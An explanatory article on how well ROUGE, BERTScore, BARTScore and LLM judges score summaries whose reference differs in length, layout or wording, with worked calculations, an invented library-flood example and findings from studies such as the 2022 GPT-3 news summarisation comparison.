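# Scoring summaries when the reference and the model's output differ in form: how reliable are automatic metrics and LLM judges?

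## What does it mean for a reference summary to differ in form from the summary it scores?

In automatic summarisation, a computer program turns a long text, the *source document*, into a short one that keeps what matters. The summary being assessed is the *candidate summary*, whether a person or a program wrote it. Many evaluations compare it with a *reference summary*, a separate summary of the same source, usually written by a person.

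Evaluators turned to automatic scoring because human assessment is slow. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) would take more than 3,000 hours. DUC was a series of summarisation contests sponsored by the US standards institute NIST.

### Ways of scoring a summary

A *reference-based metric* scores a candidate by its closeness to one or more references. ROUGE, which counts shared word sequences, is the oldest in wide use. Newer ones include BERTScore, which matches words by the similarity of their representations inside a language model, and BARTScore, which uses the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other as input. A *reference-free metric* compares the candidate only with the source document.

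An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to assess summaries. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) separates direct assessment, where the judge gives one text an absolute score, from pairwise comparison, where it picks the better of two. A sample prompt for direct assessment in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge reason step by step and then give a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) adds a listwise format, in which the judge ranks several texts at once. The evaluator can also put a human-written reference into the prompt. The judge can then compare the candidate with the reference, so any difference in form between them can again affect its assessment.

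ROUGE-N, the basic version of ROUGE, is the share of all sequences of N consecutive words in the reference that also occur in the candidate. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The candidate "police kill the gunman" contains three of the four reference words, so ROUGE-1 is 0.75. It contains only one of the three reference word pairs, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 is 0.33. The candidate "the gunman kill police" reverses the meaning but gets the same two scores. A variant, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that both texts have in the same order, with gaps allowed. It gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5.

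These shares are *recall*, which is how much of the reference the candidate covers. A long candidate has more chances to match the reference's words. In *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond*, Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016) objected that recall without a length limit unfairly favours longer summaries, and they used F1 instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and *precision*, the share of the candidate's words that the reference contains. Papers often multiply all these figures by 100.

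### The parts of form

The *form* of a summary is everything about it except which facts it conveys. It includes length, layout (bullet points, a headline, keywords or running prose) and the order of the facts, which can follow the source or start with the outcome. It also includes wording, which can be *extractive*, copying phrases from the source, or *abstractive*, restating the content in new words.

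These choices depend on the summary's purpose. *Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) lists several uses for a summary, which are helping a reader find a text, previewing it, replacing it, refreshing the memory of it, and prompting someone to read it. In her worked case, public librarians receive summaries of book reviews to help them decide what to buy. They may not have the reviews to hand, so the summary has to replace the review. She concluded that it should be running text that covers the whole review and reports what the reviewer discussed and thought. She considered a general-purpose summary an illusion, because no single summary could suit every context. Purpose also affects which facts a summary includes, so two summaries for different readers will usually differ in content as well as form, and a score for their similarity combines both differences.

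### Where standard references come from

Most research on news summarisation relies on references written for another purpose. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) calls this "incidental supervision" because the dataset builders adapted text already on news websites.

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading test for machines. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the *Daily Mail*, both of which print bullet-point highlights beside their stories. They blanked out one name at a time in the bullets to make fill-in-the-gap questions. A year later, Nallapati and colleagues put the names back and joined each story's bullets, in their original order, into a summary of several sentences. The summaries average 53 words and the articles 766.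 Because the highlights need not connect to one another, the joined text can seem disjointed. Zhang and colleagues reproduce one reference, about an expensive handbag, in which the brand name Hermès appears only at the end, with no clear link to the rest.

*Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, a dataset built from 226,711 BBC articles. Each article came with an introductory sentence written by a professional, typically the article's author. XSum separates this sentence from the article and uses it as the reference, treating it as an answer to "What is the article about?" These references average 23 words and are far more abstractive than the CNN and *Daily Mail* bullets. In XSum, 83% of the reference's word pairs do not occur in the article, compared with about 54% for CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

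The difference in form shows in the ROUGE-2 scores of a program that copies the opening of each article. Narayan and colleagues found that it scored 18.4 out of 100 on the *Daily Mail*, 11.1 on CNN and 1.6 on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles. Form does not account for the whole gap, because the articles differ between the datasets and the program copied three or four sentences for the first two but only one for XSum. But even when the researchers used the reference to pick the best single sentence from each BBC article, the score reached only 8.8. No one-sentence extractive summary could score higher, however useful it might be to a reader.

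DUC 2004 is the exception because its organisers commissioned the references. For the task of summarising single documents, NIST told its writers to use at most 75 characters, including spaces, and to imagine a reader scanning a list of such summaries to choose which documents to read in full. A headline, a list of key terms or a sentence were all acceptable, so the references differ in layout even among themselves. According to NIST's *DUC 2004* task page, the organisers cut off longer submissions at the limit, gave no bonus for shorter ones, and scored this task by ROUGE alone. They had told human assessors to define overlap between two summaries as shared facts, but for very short summaries they relaxed this to shared mentions of people, places, things and events, because a list of keywords may not express a complete fact.

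### One story, three good summaries

An invented news item shows how far such forms can drift apart:

> A water main burst beside the central library in Harwick on Monday night and sent a metre of water into its basement. The water damaged about 4,000 local history books on the lower shelves. The council is freezing them at a plant in Leeds to stop mould from spreading. Nobody was in the building at the time. The library, which serves some 300 readers a day, will not reopen until 12 May.

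As highlights beside the article:

- Burst pipe floods Harwick library
- 4,000 local-history books soaked
- Doors shut until 12 May

As a single sentence:

> The library in Harwick has closed until 12 May after flooding from a broken water main damaged 4,000 books.

As a paragraph:

> A water main burst beside the Harwick library on Monday night and flooded its basement. The water damaged about 4,000 books on local history, which the council is now freezing to stop mould. The building will not reopen until 12 May.

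All three summaries cover the flood, the damage to the books and the closure, and an editor could use any of them. The paragraph copies much of its wording from the article, while the other two mostly rephrase it. The table gives their ROUGE scores against each other, on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated without stemming. The last row adds a faulty set of bullets, identical to the first set except that "library" is changed to "school" and "May" to "June".

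| Reference | Candidate | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets | Single sentence | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Bullets | Paragraph | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Single sentence | Paragraph | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Bullets | Faulty bullets | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The faulty bullets give the wrong building and month but still score about twice as high on ROUGE-1 F1 as either accurate summary in another form. Length alone can also reverse a ranking. With the bullets as reference, the 41-word paragraph scores higher than the 19-word sentence on recall but lower on F1. Order also affects scores. The sentence mentions the closure before the books and the bullets mention it after, so only four of their seven shared words appear in the same order. ROUGE-L, applied to each summary as one string of words, gives the sentence an F1 of 0.24.

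How to interpret a low score depends on an assumption that *References Matter* (2025) spells out, that a system's output is better the more it resembles the reference, because resemblance makes it more human-like. This holds only if the reference is good and distance from it reflects worse content or writing. The library example meets the first condition but not the second. Sparck Jones had already doubted the first in 1998. She pointed out that studies of document indexing had found automatic index descriptions as effective for retrieval as manual ones, even when the two were of quite different types, so a human product is not necessarily the best standard. She would have kept comparison with human summaries only as a rough, preliminary tool, but it is still widely used. Among summarisation papers from three conference series in 2023 and 2024, *References Matter* found ROUGE in 79% and BERTScore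 in 44%.

### How researchers test a metric

Researchers justify a metric by its agreement with human ratings. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) describes the usual measure, *system-level correlation*. Several systems summarise the same documents, and the researcher averages each system's metric scores and, separately, its human ratings over those documents. The correlation between the two averages across systems measures how closely the metric's ranking of the systems matches the human ranking.

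Kendall's tau is a common choice of correlation for this. It takes every possible pair of systems and asks whether the metric and the human raters put the same one on top. If they agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, and there are no ties, then

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Tau runs from −1, for reversed order, to 1, for the same order. Suppose a metric ranks four systems A, B, C, D and people rank them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With ties, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)), where T counts the pairs that tie only in the metric and U those that tie only in the human ratings. In the CNN/DailyMail experiment of Zhang and colleagues, ROUGE-L had a tau of 0.72 with human ratings of relevance. Ties aside, it ordered about 86% of the pairs as the raters did.

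How well a metric correlates with human scores depends heavily on what the humans rated. In the original ROUGE paper's tests, correlations reached 0.99 for summaries of about 100 words. But the human scores were for coverage. Assessors estimated how much of the content of one manual summary each candidate contained. The tests therefore show that counting shared words can approximate the judgment of a person who compares a candidate with a reference, but not that a candidate very different from the reference is a poor summary.

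The correlation depends just as much on which systems are in the pool. A pool with very good and very bad systems contains many pairs that are easy to rank, and these raise the correlation. When Deutsch and colleagues kept only pairs whose ROUGE-1 scores differed by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, the correlation with human ratings was close to zero. Half a point was also the average improvement on CNN/DailyMail reported in the papers they surveyed. The mix of forms in the pool also affects the correlation. The 16 systems in SummEval, one of the two collections of human ratings they used, predate large language models and were trained on reference summaries. Such *imitating systems* tend to write in the form of the references, so a metric could penalise every other form severely and still correlate well with the human ratings. A *prompted system* is a general language model that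 is asked for a summary without being trained on the dataset's references, so its summaries need not take that form.

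## How do BERTScore and BARTScore turn a difference in form into a difference in score?

ROUGE gives a candidate no credit for "closed" when the reference has "shut". BERTScore and BARTScore use language models to give credit for such rewording, so a paraphrase usually lowers the score less than it does under ROUGE. But both metrics still score each token (a word or piece of a word) and average the results. A token that fits badly lowers the average by the same amount whether it belongs to an error, a true detail missing from the reference, or an unusual but accurate choice of words.

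### BERTScore step by step

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) built BERTScore on BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Related models also work, and for English the researchers recommend the large version of RoBERTa. The model turns each token in the reference and the candidate into a *contextual embedding*, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. "Bank" therefore gets different embeddings beside "river" and "loan".

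The program then computes the cosine of the angle between each reference token's embedding and each candidate token's embedding. The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. For a reference of k tokens and a candidate of m tokens, this gives a table of cosines with k rows and m columns.

Each token takes as its match the most similar token in the other text. Recall is the average over the reference tokens, precision is the average over the candidate tokens, and F1 combines the two as it does in ROUGE:

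R = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

P = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(rᵢ, cⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here rᵢ is the embedding of the i-th reference token and cⱼ that of the j-th candidate token. The matching is *greedy*, meaning that several tokens can be matched to the same one. Adding text to a candidate gives every reference token more possible matches, so recall cannot fall, except through small shifts in the embeddings when the context changes. Added text lowers precision unless the new tokens also match the reference well.

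Suppose a reference has four tokens. One candidate has eight tokens. Four of them match the reference at 0.90, and the other four, which add a detail, match at 0.50. Another candidate paraphrases the reference in four tokens, which each match at 0.80.

| Candidate | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tokens, with an extra detail | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Four-token paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

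The paraphrase has a higher F1 than the longer candidate, although it adds nothing to the reference and renders it less closely. The longer candidate's extra detail may be true and important, but the calculation doesn't use the source document. The result is also fragile, because the longer candidate would have the higher F1 if its four extra tokens matched at anything above 0.54. It already scores higher on recall alone.

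The same arithmetic explains why a wrong fact in the right form can lower the score so little. The faulty bullets in the library example repeat 13 of the reference's 15 words. Suppose those 13 match at 1.00 and the two wrong words, "school" and "June", match at 0.50. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.93. An accurate summary in another form would need to match the reference at 0.93 on average to score the same. In practice the faulty bullets could score even higher, because "school" and "library" occur in the same position in otherwise identical headlines, so their embeddings may well have a similarity above 0.50.

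By default all tokens count equally, including articles and punctuation. An optional weighting gives more influence to rare words. The weight of a word is its *inverse document frequency* (idf):

idf(w) = −log(share of the references that contain w)

A word that occurs in half of the references has a weight of 0.69, and one that occurs in 1% of them has a weight of 4.61. Because the weights come only from the references, they depend on the references' form. If the references are headlines that seldom contain "which" or "the", these words will count heavily in the precision of a candidate written in full sentences. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues found that the weighting sometimes helped a little in translation, and they left it out of most of their experiments.

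### What rescaling changes

A cosine can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, but BERTScores in practice fall in a narrow band near the top. To make them easier to read, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues introduced *baseline rescaling*. They paired random sentences from a large collection of web text, one million pairs for each language and model, and averaged the BERTScores of these unrelated pairs. This average is the baseline b. A raw score x then becomes

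x′ = (x − b) / (1 − b)

so that an unrelated pair scores about 0 and a perfect match still scores 1.

The documentation for the researchers' own software package, *bert-score 0.3.13*, reports an F1 of 0.959 for one pair of sample files before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. The baseline is the average score for unrelated sentences with this model, so a raw score of 0.85 looks excellent but is barely better than chance. Rescaling divides every difference between scores by 1 − 0.83, which makes the gaps between candidates about six times as wide. It lowered the average score on a set of German–English translations from 0.93 to 0.58, according to *rescale baseline*, a note on the method.

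Rescaling cannot change a ranking if the same baseline applies throughout. Subtracting the same number from every score and dividing by the same positive number keeps the scores in order, and the same holds for averages over many documents. With a baseline of 0.30, the two candidates in the table move from 0.79 and 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.71, so the penalty for the longer text remains. But rankings become meaningless when an evaluator mixes raw and rescaled scores, or scores from different embedding models, since each model has its own baseline.

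Rescaling precision and recall before combining them into F1 can reverse a ranking, even with a single baseline. Suppose the four extra tokens in the example matched at 0.55. The longer candidate would then have a raw F1 of 0.803, higher than the paraphrase's. But with precision and recall rescaled first, its F1 would be 0.711, lower than the paraphrase's 0.714. The official software avoids this by rescaling F1 directly.

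### What the early tests of BERTScore covered

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues motivated BERTScore with an example based on the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU, the standard word-matching metric in translation, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter has the right meaning. They tested BERTScore on 363 systems for translation and image captioning, but none for summarisation. On individual German–English translations from a 2018 evaluation campaign, BERTScore F1 had a Kendall's tau of 0.55 with human judgments, against 0.42 for BLEU.

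The researchers also tested whether the metrics could tell paraphrases from sentences that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.50. BERTScore F1 reached 0.69 and BLEU 0.53. Contextual embeddings capture some, but far from all, of the meaning that word order carries.

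These are advantages over counting words. But a translation and its reference have the same content and usually a similar length, so the translation tests provide little evidence about mismatches between summaries. The captioning results are closer to that case. Across 12 systems from a 2015 captioning contest, the researchers correlated each system's BERTScore with the share of its captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. This is probably because a caption can correctly mention things in the picture that the reference captions leave out, which lowers its precision. A summary can also correctly include details from its source document that the reference summary leaves out.

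He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged good summaries and checked whether their scores fell. They used the original references for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles as candidates and ten newly written human summaries of each article as references. As they cut more text from the end of the candidates, BERTScore recall fell, but precision rose enough to keep F1 from falling. The researchers suspect that different summaries of one article resemble each other most at the beginning, so cutting the end removes the tokens with the poorest matches.

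In He and colleagues' main translation data, where candidate and reference differed by only a few tokens, every metric passed the truncation test. Whether a metric fails the test therefore seems to depend on how much two good texts differ. They advise evaluators to report precision, recall and F1 together, or to give recall more weight in F1.

### BARTScore step by step

BARTScore (Yuan, Neubig and Liu, 2021) uses BART, a language model that reads one text and generates another, rather than a table of similarities. At each step, BART assigns a probability to every token that could come next. BARTScore gives BART a text that already exists and records the probability of each token in that text in turn.

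Let x be the text that BART reads and y₁ to yₘ the tokens of the text it scores. Then

BARTScore = (1/m) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The expression after "log" is the probability of token t given x and all the tokens before t. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the highest possible score is 0, and scores closer to 0 are better.

Suppose a summary has four tokens with a probability of 0.5, a log-probability of −0.69 each, and one unusual word with a probability of 0.01, a log-probability of −4.61. The average is −1.48, and the unusual word accounts for more than 60% of the total. Adding five predictable tokens with a probability of 0.9, or −0.11 each, improves the average by almost half, to −0.79, even though the unusual word is still there and the added tokens may contribute nothing of interest.

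This dilution comes from dividing by the number of tokens. With a plain sum, the score would fall from −7.38 to −7.90, and every extra token would lower it further. Averaging removes that automatic penalty for length, but it also means that padding a summary with predictable text can raise its score.

Lu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis*, calculate BARTScore for a faulty translation. The reference is "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday", and the candidate has "Jerry" for "Mike", "Friday" for "Thursday" and an added "happily". Its score is −3.81. The token "Jerry" has a log-probability of −15.90 and accounts for about a third of the total. Replacing it with "Mike" raises the score to −2.85, and then deleting "happily" raises it to −1.89. The invented adverb lowered the score as much as the wrong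 name did. Both were errors, but the formula has no separate term for truth, so an accurate word that BART assigns a tiny probability, such as a rare synonym, would lower the average in the same way.

### Direction and training data

The formula leaves open which text BART reads and which it scores. Yuan and colleagues define four versions.

| Version | Text BART reads | Text whose tokens it scores |
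|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Source document | Candidate |
| Precision | Reference | Candidate |
| Recall | Candidate | Reference |
| F-score | Mean of precision and recall | Mean of precision and recall |

A difference in form affects each version of BARTScore differently. The faithfulness version never uses the reference, so the reference's form cannot affect it, but the candidate's wording and length can. In the precision version, a candidate in full sentences may score badly against a reference in clipped bullets, because BART has to predict words that the bullets do not contain. A candidate can also offset its unlikely words by adding predictable ones, as in the example. The recall version prevents this because it averages over the reference's tokens, whose number is the same for every candidate. But if the reference is a terse note with odd wording, a candidate that happens to contain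 the same odd words makes them much easier to predict than an accurate paraphrase does.

The version of BART, or *checkpoint*, matters as much as the direction. Yuan and colleagues compared the original model with one trained further, or *fine-tuned*, on CNN/DailyMail summaries, and with another that was then also trained on pairs of paraphrases. Fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail raises the probability of text that looks like the references in that dataset. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 84%, about equal to the human result, in a test where the metric had to choose the factually correct one of two summary sentences. Additional training on paraphrases lowered accuracy to 79%. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) likewise found that BARTScore agreed better with human ratings of factual consistency after fine-tuning on data from the same domain.

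The choice of direction and checkpoint can reverse the sign of the correlation with human ratings. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) computed several versions for summaries from Newsroom, a collection of news articles with summaries by seven methods. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau.

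| Direction | Original BART | Fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Source to candidate | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Reference to candidate | −0.31 | 0.32 |
| Candidate to reference | 0.33 | 0.24 |

These are correlations with coherence ratings among summaries of the same article. When the original BART took the reference as input, more coherent summaries tended to get lower scores.

Raw BARTScore values also depend on the checkpoint and the direction of scoring. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the same summaries from one BART system scored −0.27 using a BART model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail with the source as input, and −3.79 using the paraphrase checkpoint with the reference as input. These scores average different conditional probabilities, and no baseline converts one into the other. Readers can't properly interpret a BARTScore or compare it with another paper's unless the paper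 reports the direction and checkpoint.

Even a stock phrase can change how well the metric works. When Yuan and colleagues inserted "such as" before the text to be scored, the metric's correlation with human judgments of the same German–English translations rose from 0.21 to 0.24.

### The case for BARTScore

Yuan and colleagues tested BARTScore in 22 settings, and it outperformed the best existing metrics in 16 of them. Their tests included summarisation, which the original BERTScore study did not. On SummEval, which contains summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, the version of BARTScore fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail had a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings of coherence, compared with 0.28 for BERTScore and 0.17 for ROUGE-1. For factual accuracy, the correlation was 0.38 for BARTScore and 0.11 for BERTScore.

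But these advantages come from the faithfulness direction, which scores a summary by its probability given the source and uses no reference. They show that this probability is informative about coherence and accuracy, but not how well BARTScore works when the reference has a different form. For human scores that measured how much of the reference's content a summary covered, Yuan and colleagues used the recall direction, and the same checkpoint reached 0.48, slightly below the 0.50 of ROUGE-1.

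Form also seems to affect the faithfulness direction. The correlation between BARTScore's CNN/DailyMail checkpoint and human ratings of factual accuracy was 0.74 on 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, but 0.18 on 239 of the more abstractive XSum summaries. BERTScore's correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.02. The two sets differ in their articles and in the systems that wrote the summaries, so the drop cannot be attributed to wording alone. Still, it fits how both metrics work. An invented phrase stands out as a poor match or an unlikely token when most of the summary is copied, but when the whole summary is in new words, a correct restatement can score as low as an error.

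Later ratings separate closeness to the reference from quality more clearly. For *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), annotators rated the output of 12 systems fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. Against ratings of how similar a summary's content was to the reference, BERTScore F1 ranked the systems with a tau of 0.78 and BARTScore's F-score with a tau of 0.66. Against ratings of how well the summary covered the important content of the source, both metrics had a tau of −0.18. The coverage ratings rose strongly with length, and every system wrote more on average than the references, so annotators may have been rewarding length as well as coverage. Either way, the two metrics measured resemblance to the reference well but were not a useful guide to what readers preferred when they had the source in front of them.

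### Why fluent, copied and familiar text scores well

A high BARTScore means that BART assigns the text a high probability. Ordinary grammar and stock phrases raise the score because they make each next word easier to predict. When BART is given the source article, copying raises the score too, because after a few words of a sentence from the article, the next word of that sentence is a likely continuation. This is especially true for the checkpoint fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail, whose reference summaries copy much of their wording from the articles.

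He and colleagues tested extreme cases of these tendencies. In one test they used the source document itself as the candidate, and most versions of BARTScore, as well as BERTScore recall, failed to score it below a human summary. BERTScore recall fails because greedy matching can find a close match somewhere in a whole article for almost any word in the reference. In another test they added repetition, which makes text easy to predict, and every version of BARTScore failed. BERTScore does not appear among the failures on that test, even though greedy matching lets repeated tokens all match the same token.

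A summariser usually chooses tokens that its model assigns a high probability, so a metric that scores the summary with the same model and the same source is almost bound to give it a high average. He and colleagues fine-tuned BART and T5, another text-to-text model, on CNN/DailyMail and used each model to write summaries and to score both sets. The smaller BART model gave its own summaries −0.27 and those of the comparable T5 model −0.39, while the T5 model gave its own −0.23 and BART's −0.34. The two models ranked the sets in opposite orders, so at least one ranking must be wrong.

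### The "narcissistic evaluators" study

In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) examined this effect on a larger scale, using 20 evaluators: six versions of BARTScore, seven of T5Score, six of GPTScore and one based on a Cohere model. T5Score and GPTScore apply BARTScore's log-probability formula with other models, and GPTScore can also include a description of the task. The underlying models differed in size, and some had no fine-tuning for summarisation while others were fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail or XSum.

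The same models also wrote the summaries, for 500 documents from each of the two datasets. Every evaluator scored every model's summaries in two settings: reference-free, where it was given the source document, and reference-based, where it was given the human reference. In both settings, it scored the candidate's tokens.

Since raw scores from different models are not comparable, the researchers rescaled them separately for each evaluator:

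scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The summariser with the best average under an evaluator gets 1 and the one with the worst gets 0. This scaling shows which summariser an evaluator ranks highest, but it hides how large the original differences were. A scaled gap of 0.5 could come from a large or tiny difference in log-probability.

Evaluators tended to give high scores to summaries from their own underlying model, most clearly when size and fine-tuning also matched. T5-based evaluators gave T5 summaries higher scores than the other evaluators did, and BARTScore did the same for BART summaries. Differences in quality cannot explain this pattern, because a summary's quality does not depend on which evaluator scores it. A smaller check used SummEval, where experts had rated BART and T5 summaries almost equally, with averages of 4.57 and 4.52 out of 5. The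 T5-based and BART-based evaluators again each gave higher scores to their own model's summaries.

The effect was much stronger without a reference. In that setting, the evaluator repeats the summariser's task, conditioning on the same article and assigning probabilities to the words the summariser chose. With a reference, it conditions on a text the summariser never saw, so its probabilities match the summariser's choices less closely. Some bias remains because the evaluator still scores the words of the candidate summary. He et al. also found a weaker effect with a reference.

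Some of the preference was for a familiar form rather than a familiar model. T5 evaluators fine-tuned on XSum scored BART summarisers fine-tuned on XSum higher than T5 models without fine-tuning, even on CNN/DailyMail articles, whose references are not one-sentence summaries. XSum evaluators also scored shorter summaries higher. Most other versions of BARTScore and GPTScore scored longer summaries higher, again mainly in the reference-free setting. Liu and colleagues conclude that an evaluator fine-tuned on XSum is suitable only for XSum-style summaries, and they advise against scoring a system with the model it was built on.

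None of the 20 evaluators agreed closely with people. Without a reference, their Spearman correlations with expert ratings on SummEval ranged from −0.17 to 0.55. With a reference, their correlations with human counts of reference facts in a second collection ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Each check used only about 100 summaries per system and covered few of the summarisers, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about which evaluator is best. Their models are also small and old by current standards. The mechanism does not depend on size, though, so it should also affect comparisons between human and model summaries, although the study did not test this. People do not choose words by a model's probabilities, so a human summary lacks the advantage of a summary from a model related to the evaluator.

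### Scores for newer models

BERTScore still has a narrow range with recent models. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) asked five open-weight models to summarise more than 35,000 abstracts, mostly from biology and medicine. The references were notes of about 25 words, written by researchers in the annotated reference lists of scientific papers. Many of the summarised papers had notes by several researchers, so Lyu and Ke could also score human notes against each other.

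| Author of the summary | Average words | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 25 | 0.882 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 0.882 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 0.872 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 0.870 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 0.859 |

All six scores lie within 0.024 of each other, although some summaries were more than twice as long as the human notes. The models had the human note's length as a target, and the one that kept closest to it scored highest among them. Apart from gpt-oss, the scores fall steadily as length rises. The models also differ in wording and quality, so the table cannot isolate the effect of length, and Lyu and Ke call for experiments that would. When they used the abstract as the reference instead, the human notes scored lowest.

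BERTScore's range is just as narrow outside summarisation. *What Comes Next?* (2026) compared BERTScore with the average of three LLM judges for 32 story-generation set-ups. On a scale from 0 to 10, BERTScore ran from 8.02 to 9.08 and the judges' average from 3.30 to 9.39. The rankings still agreed fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70. A narrow range therefore doesn't prove that BERTScore ranks badly, but it makes small differences easy to misread.

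Precision and recall can be more informative than F1. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025), GPT-4o summarised SummEval articles, and the researchers scored the summaries against 11 human references. BERTScore precision was 0.34, recall 0.59 and F1 0.41. These figures are so low that they are probably rescaled. GPT-4o also judged the summaries itself and gave them more than 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency. The researchers attribute the low BERTScore to paraphrase and differences in style, but paraphrase alone would lower both precision and recall. The large gap between the two looks more like that of the eight-token candidate in the worked example, which covered the reference and then added more. GPT-4o's high ratings don't establish that the summaries were good, because it was rating its own work.

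*References Matter* compares metric scores with human ratings of individual summaries. On SummEval, which uses older systems, BERTScore had the highest correlation of the metrics tested on every criterion except consistency. But the correlations were weak or absent, and they were generally even lower on GUMSum, where large language models wrote the summaries.

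## What happened when metrics scored models that had not been trained to imitate the references?

Until 2022, researchers tested summarisation metrics mostly on systems trained to imitate the reference summaries, so the tests rarely included good summaries that differed from the references in form. That changed when GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, began to write usable news summaries from a one-line instruction. Two studies then found that metric scores for such summaries often disagreed with readers' judgments.

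### GPT-3, BRIO and T0 in 2022

Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, compared three systems. The first was GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not, as far as the researchers knew, on the standard summarisation datasets. The second was BRIO, the leading fine-tuned summariser of the time, which had separate versions for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The third was T0, which also takes written instructions but had been trained on data that included both CNN/DailyMail and XSum.

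The researchers collected 100 articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC. All were from March to June 2022, because GPT-3 might have seen older ones in training. They asked GPT-3 to summarize each CNN article in three sentences and each BBC article in one, roughly the length of the references BRIO was trained on. Three readers per article then chose the best and worst of the three summaries, with ties allowed. The readers received no definition of quality and went by what they would like to see when browsing the web.

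The researchers computed the metric scores on 500 older articles from each of the standard test sets, which come with references. The table shows the readers' majority votes and two of the metrics.

| | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voted best, CNN 2022 | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| Voted worst, CNN 2022 | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| ROUGE-L, CNN test set | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| BERTScore, CNN test set | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.858 |
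| Voted best, BBC 2022 | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| Voted worst, BBC 2022 | 56% | 29% | 15% |
| ROUGE-L, XSum test set | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |
| BERTScore, XSum test set | 0.901 | 0.896 | 0.869 |

GPT-3 won both votes, yet every reference-based metric in the study scored it below BRIO on CNN, the *Daily Mail* and XSum. BRIO led by almost seven ROUGE points on CNN and by more than twenty on XSum. Researchers already distrusted small differences in ROUGE, but they generally took a gap of five points or more as a sign that readers would also prefer the higher-scoring model.

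The readers clearly preferred GPT-3 overall, but they often disagreed about individual articles. All three agreed that GPT-3 was best for fewer than 30% of the articles, and for more than 60% at least one reader chose the runner-up. Length explains little of the preference. GPT-3's CNN summaries were on average nine words longer than BRIO's, but the correlation between the difference in length and the difference in votes was only 0.17. For the BBC articles, where T0 was the runner-up, the correlation was 0.02.

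### What BRIO had learned from the references

BRIO's summaries had the same form as the references it was trained on. For CNN articles, it wrote short sentences, averaging 16 words, that were dense with names and figures and copied much of the article's wording. For BBC articles, it reworded far more, as the XSum references do. The share of its word pairs that did not occur in the article was 36% on CNN and 61% on the BBC. GPT-3's share was 41% on CNN and 42% on the BBC. Its instruction matched the references' number of sentences but no other aspect of their form.

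A metric that measures closeness to the reference rewards a model for habits it learned from the references as well as for facts it shares with them. T0's scores show how much training on the references can matter. T0 was trained on CNN, the *Daily Mail* and XSum, and it had a higher ROUGE-L than GPT-3 on all three. On Newsroom, which T0 was not trained on, GPT-3 scored higher on both ROUGE-L (22.2 to 21.4) and BERTScore (0.859 to 0.849). PEGASUS, a summariser fine-tuned on Newsroom's references, reached a ROUGE-L of 35.7 there.

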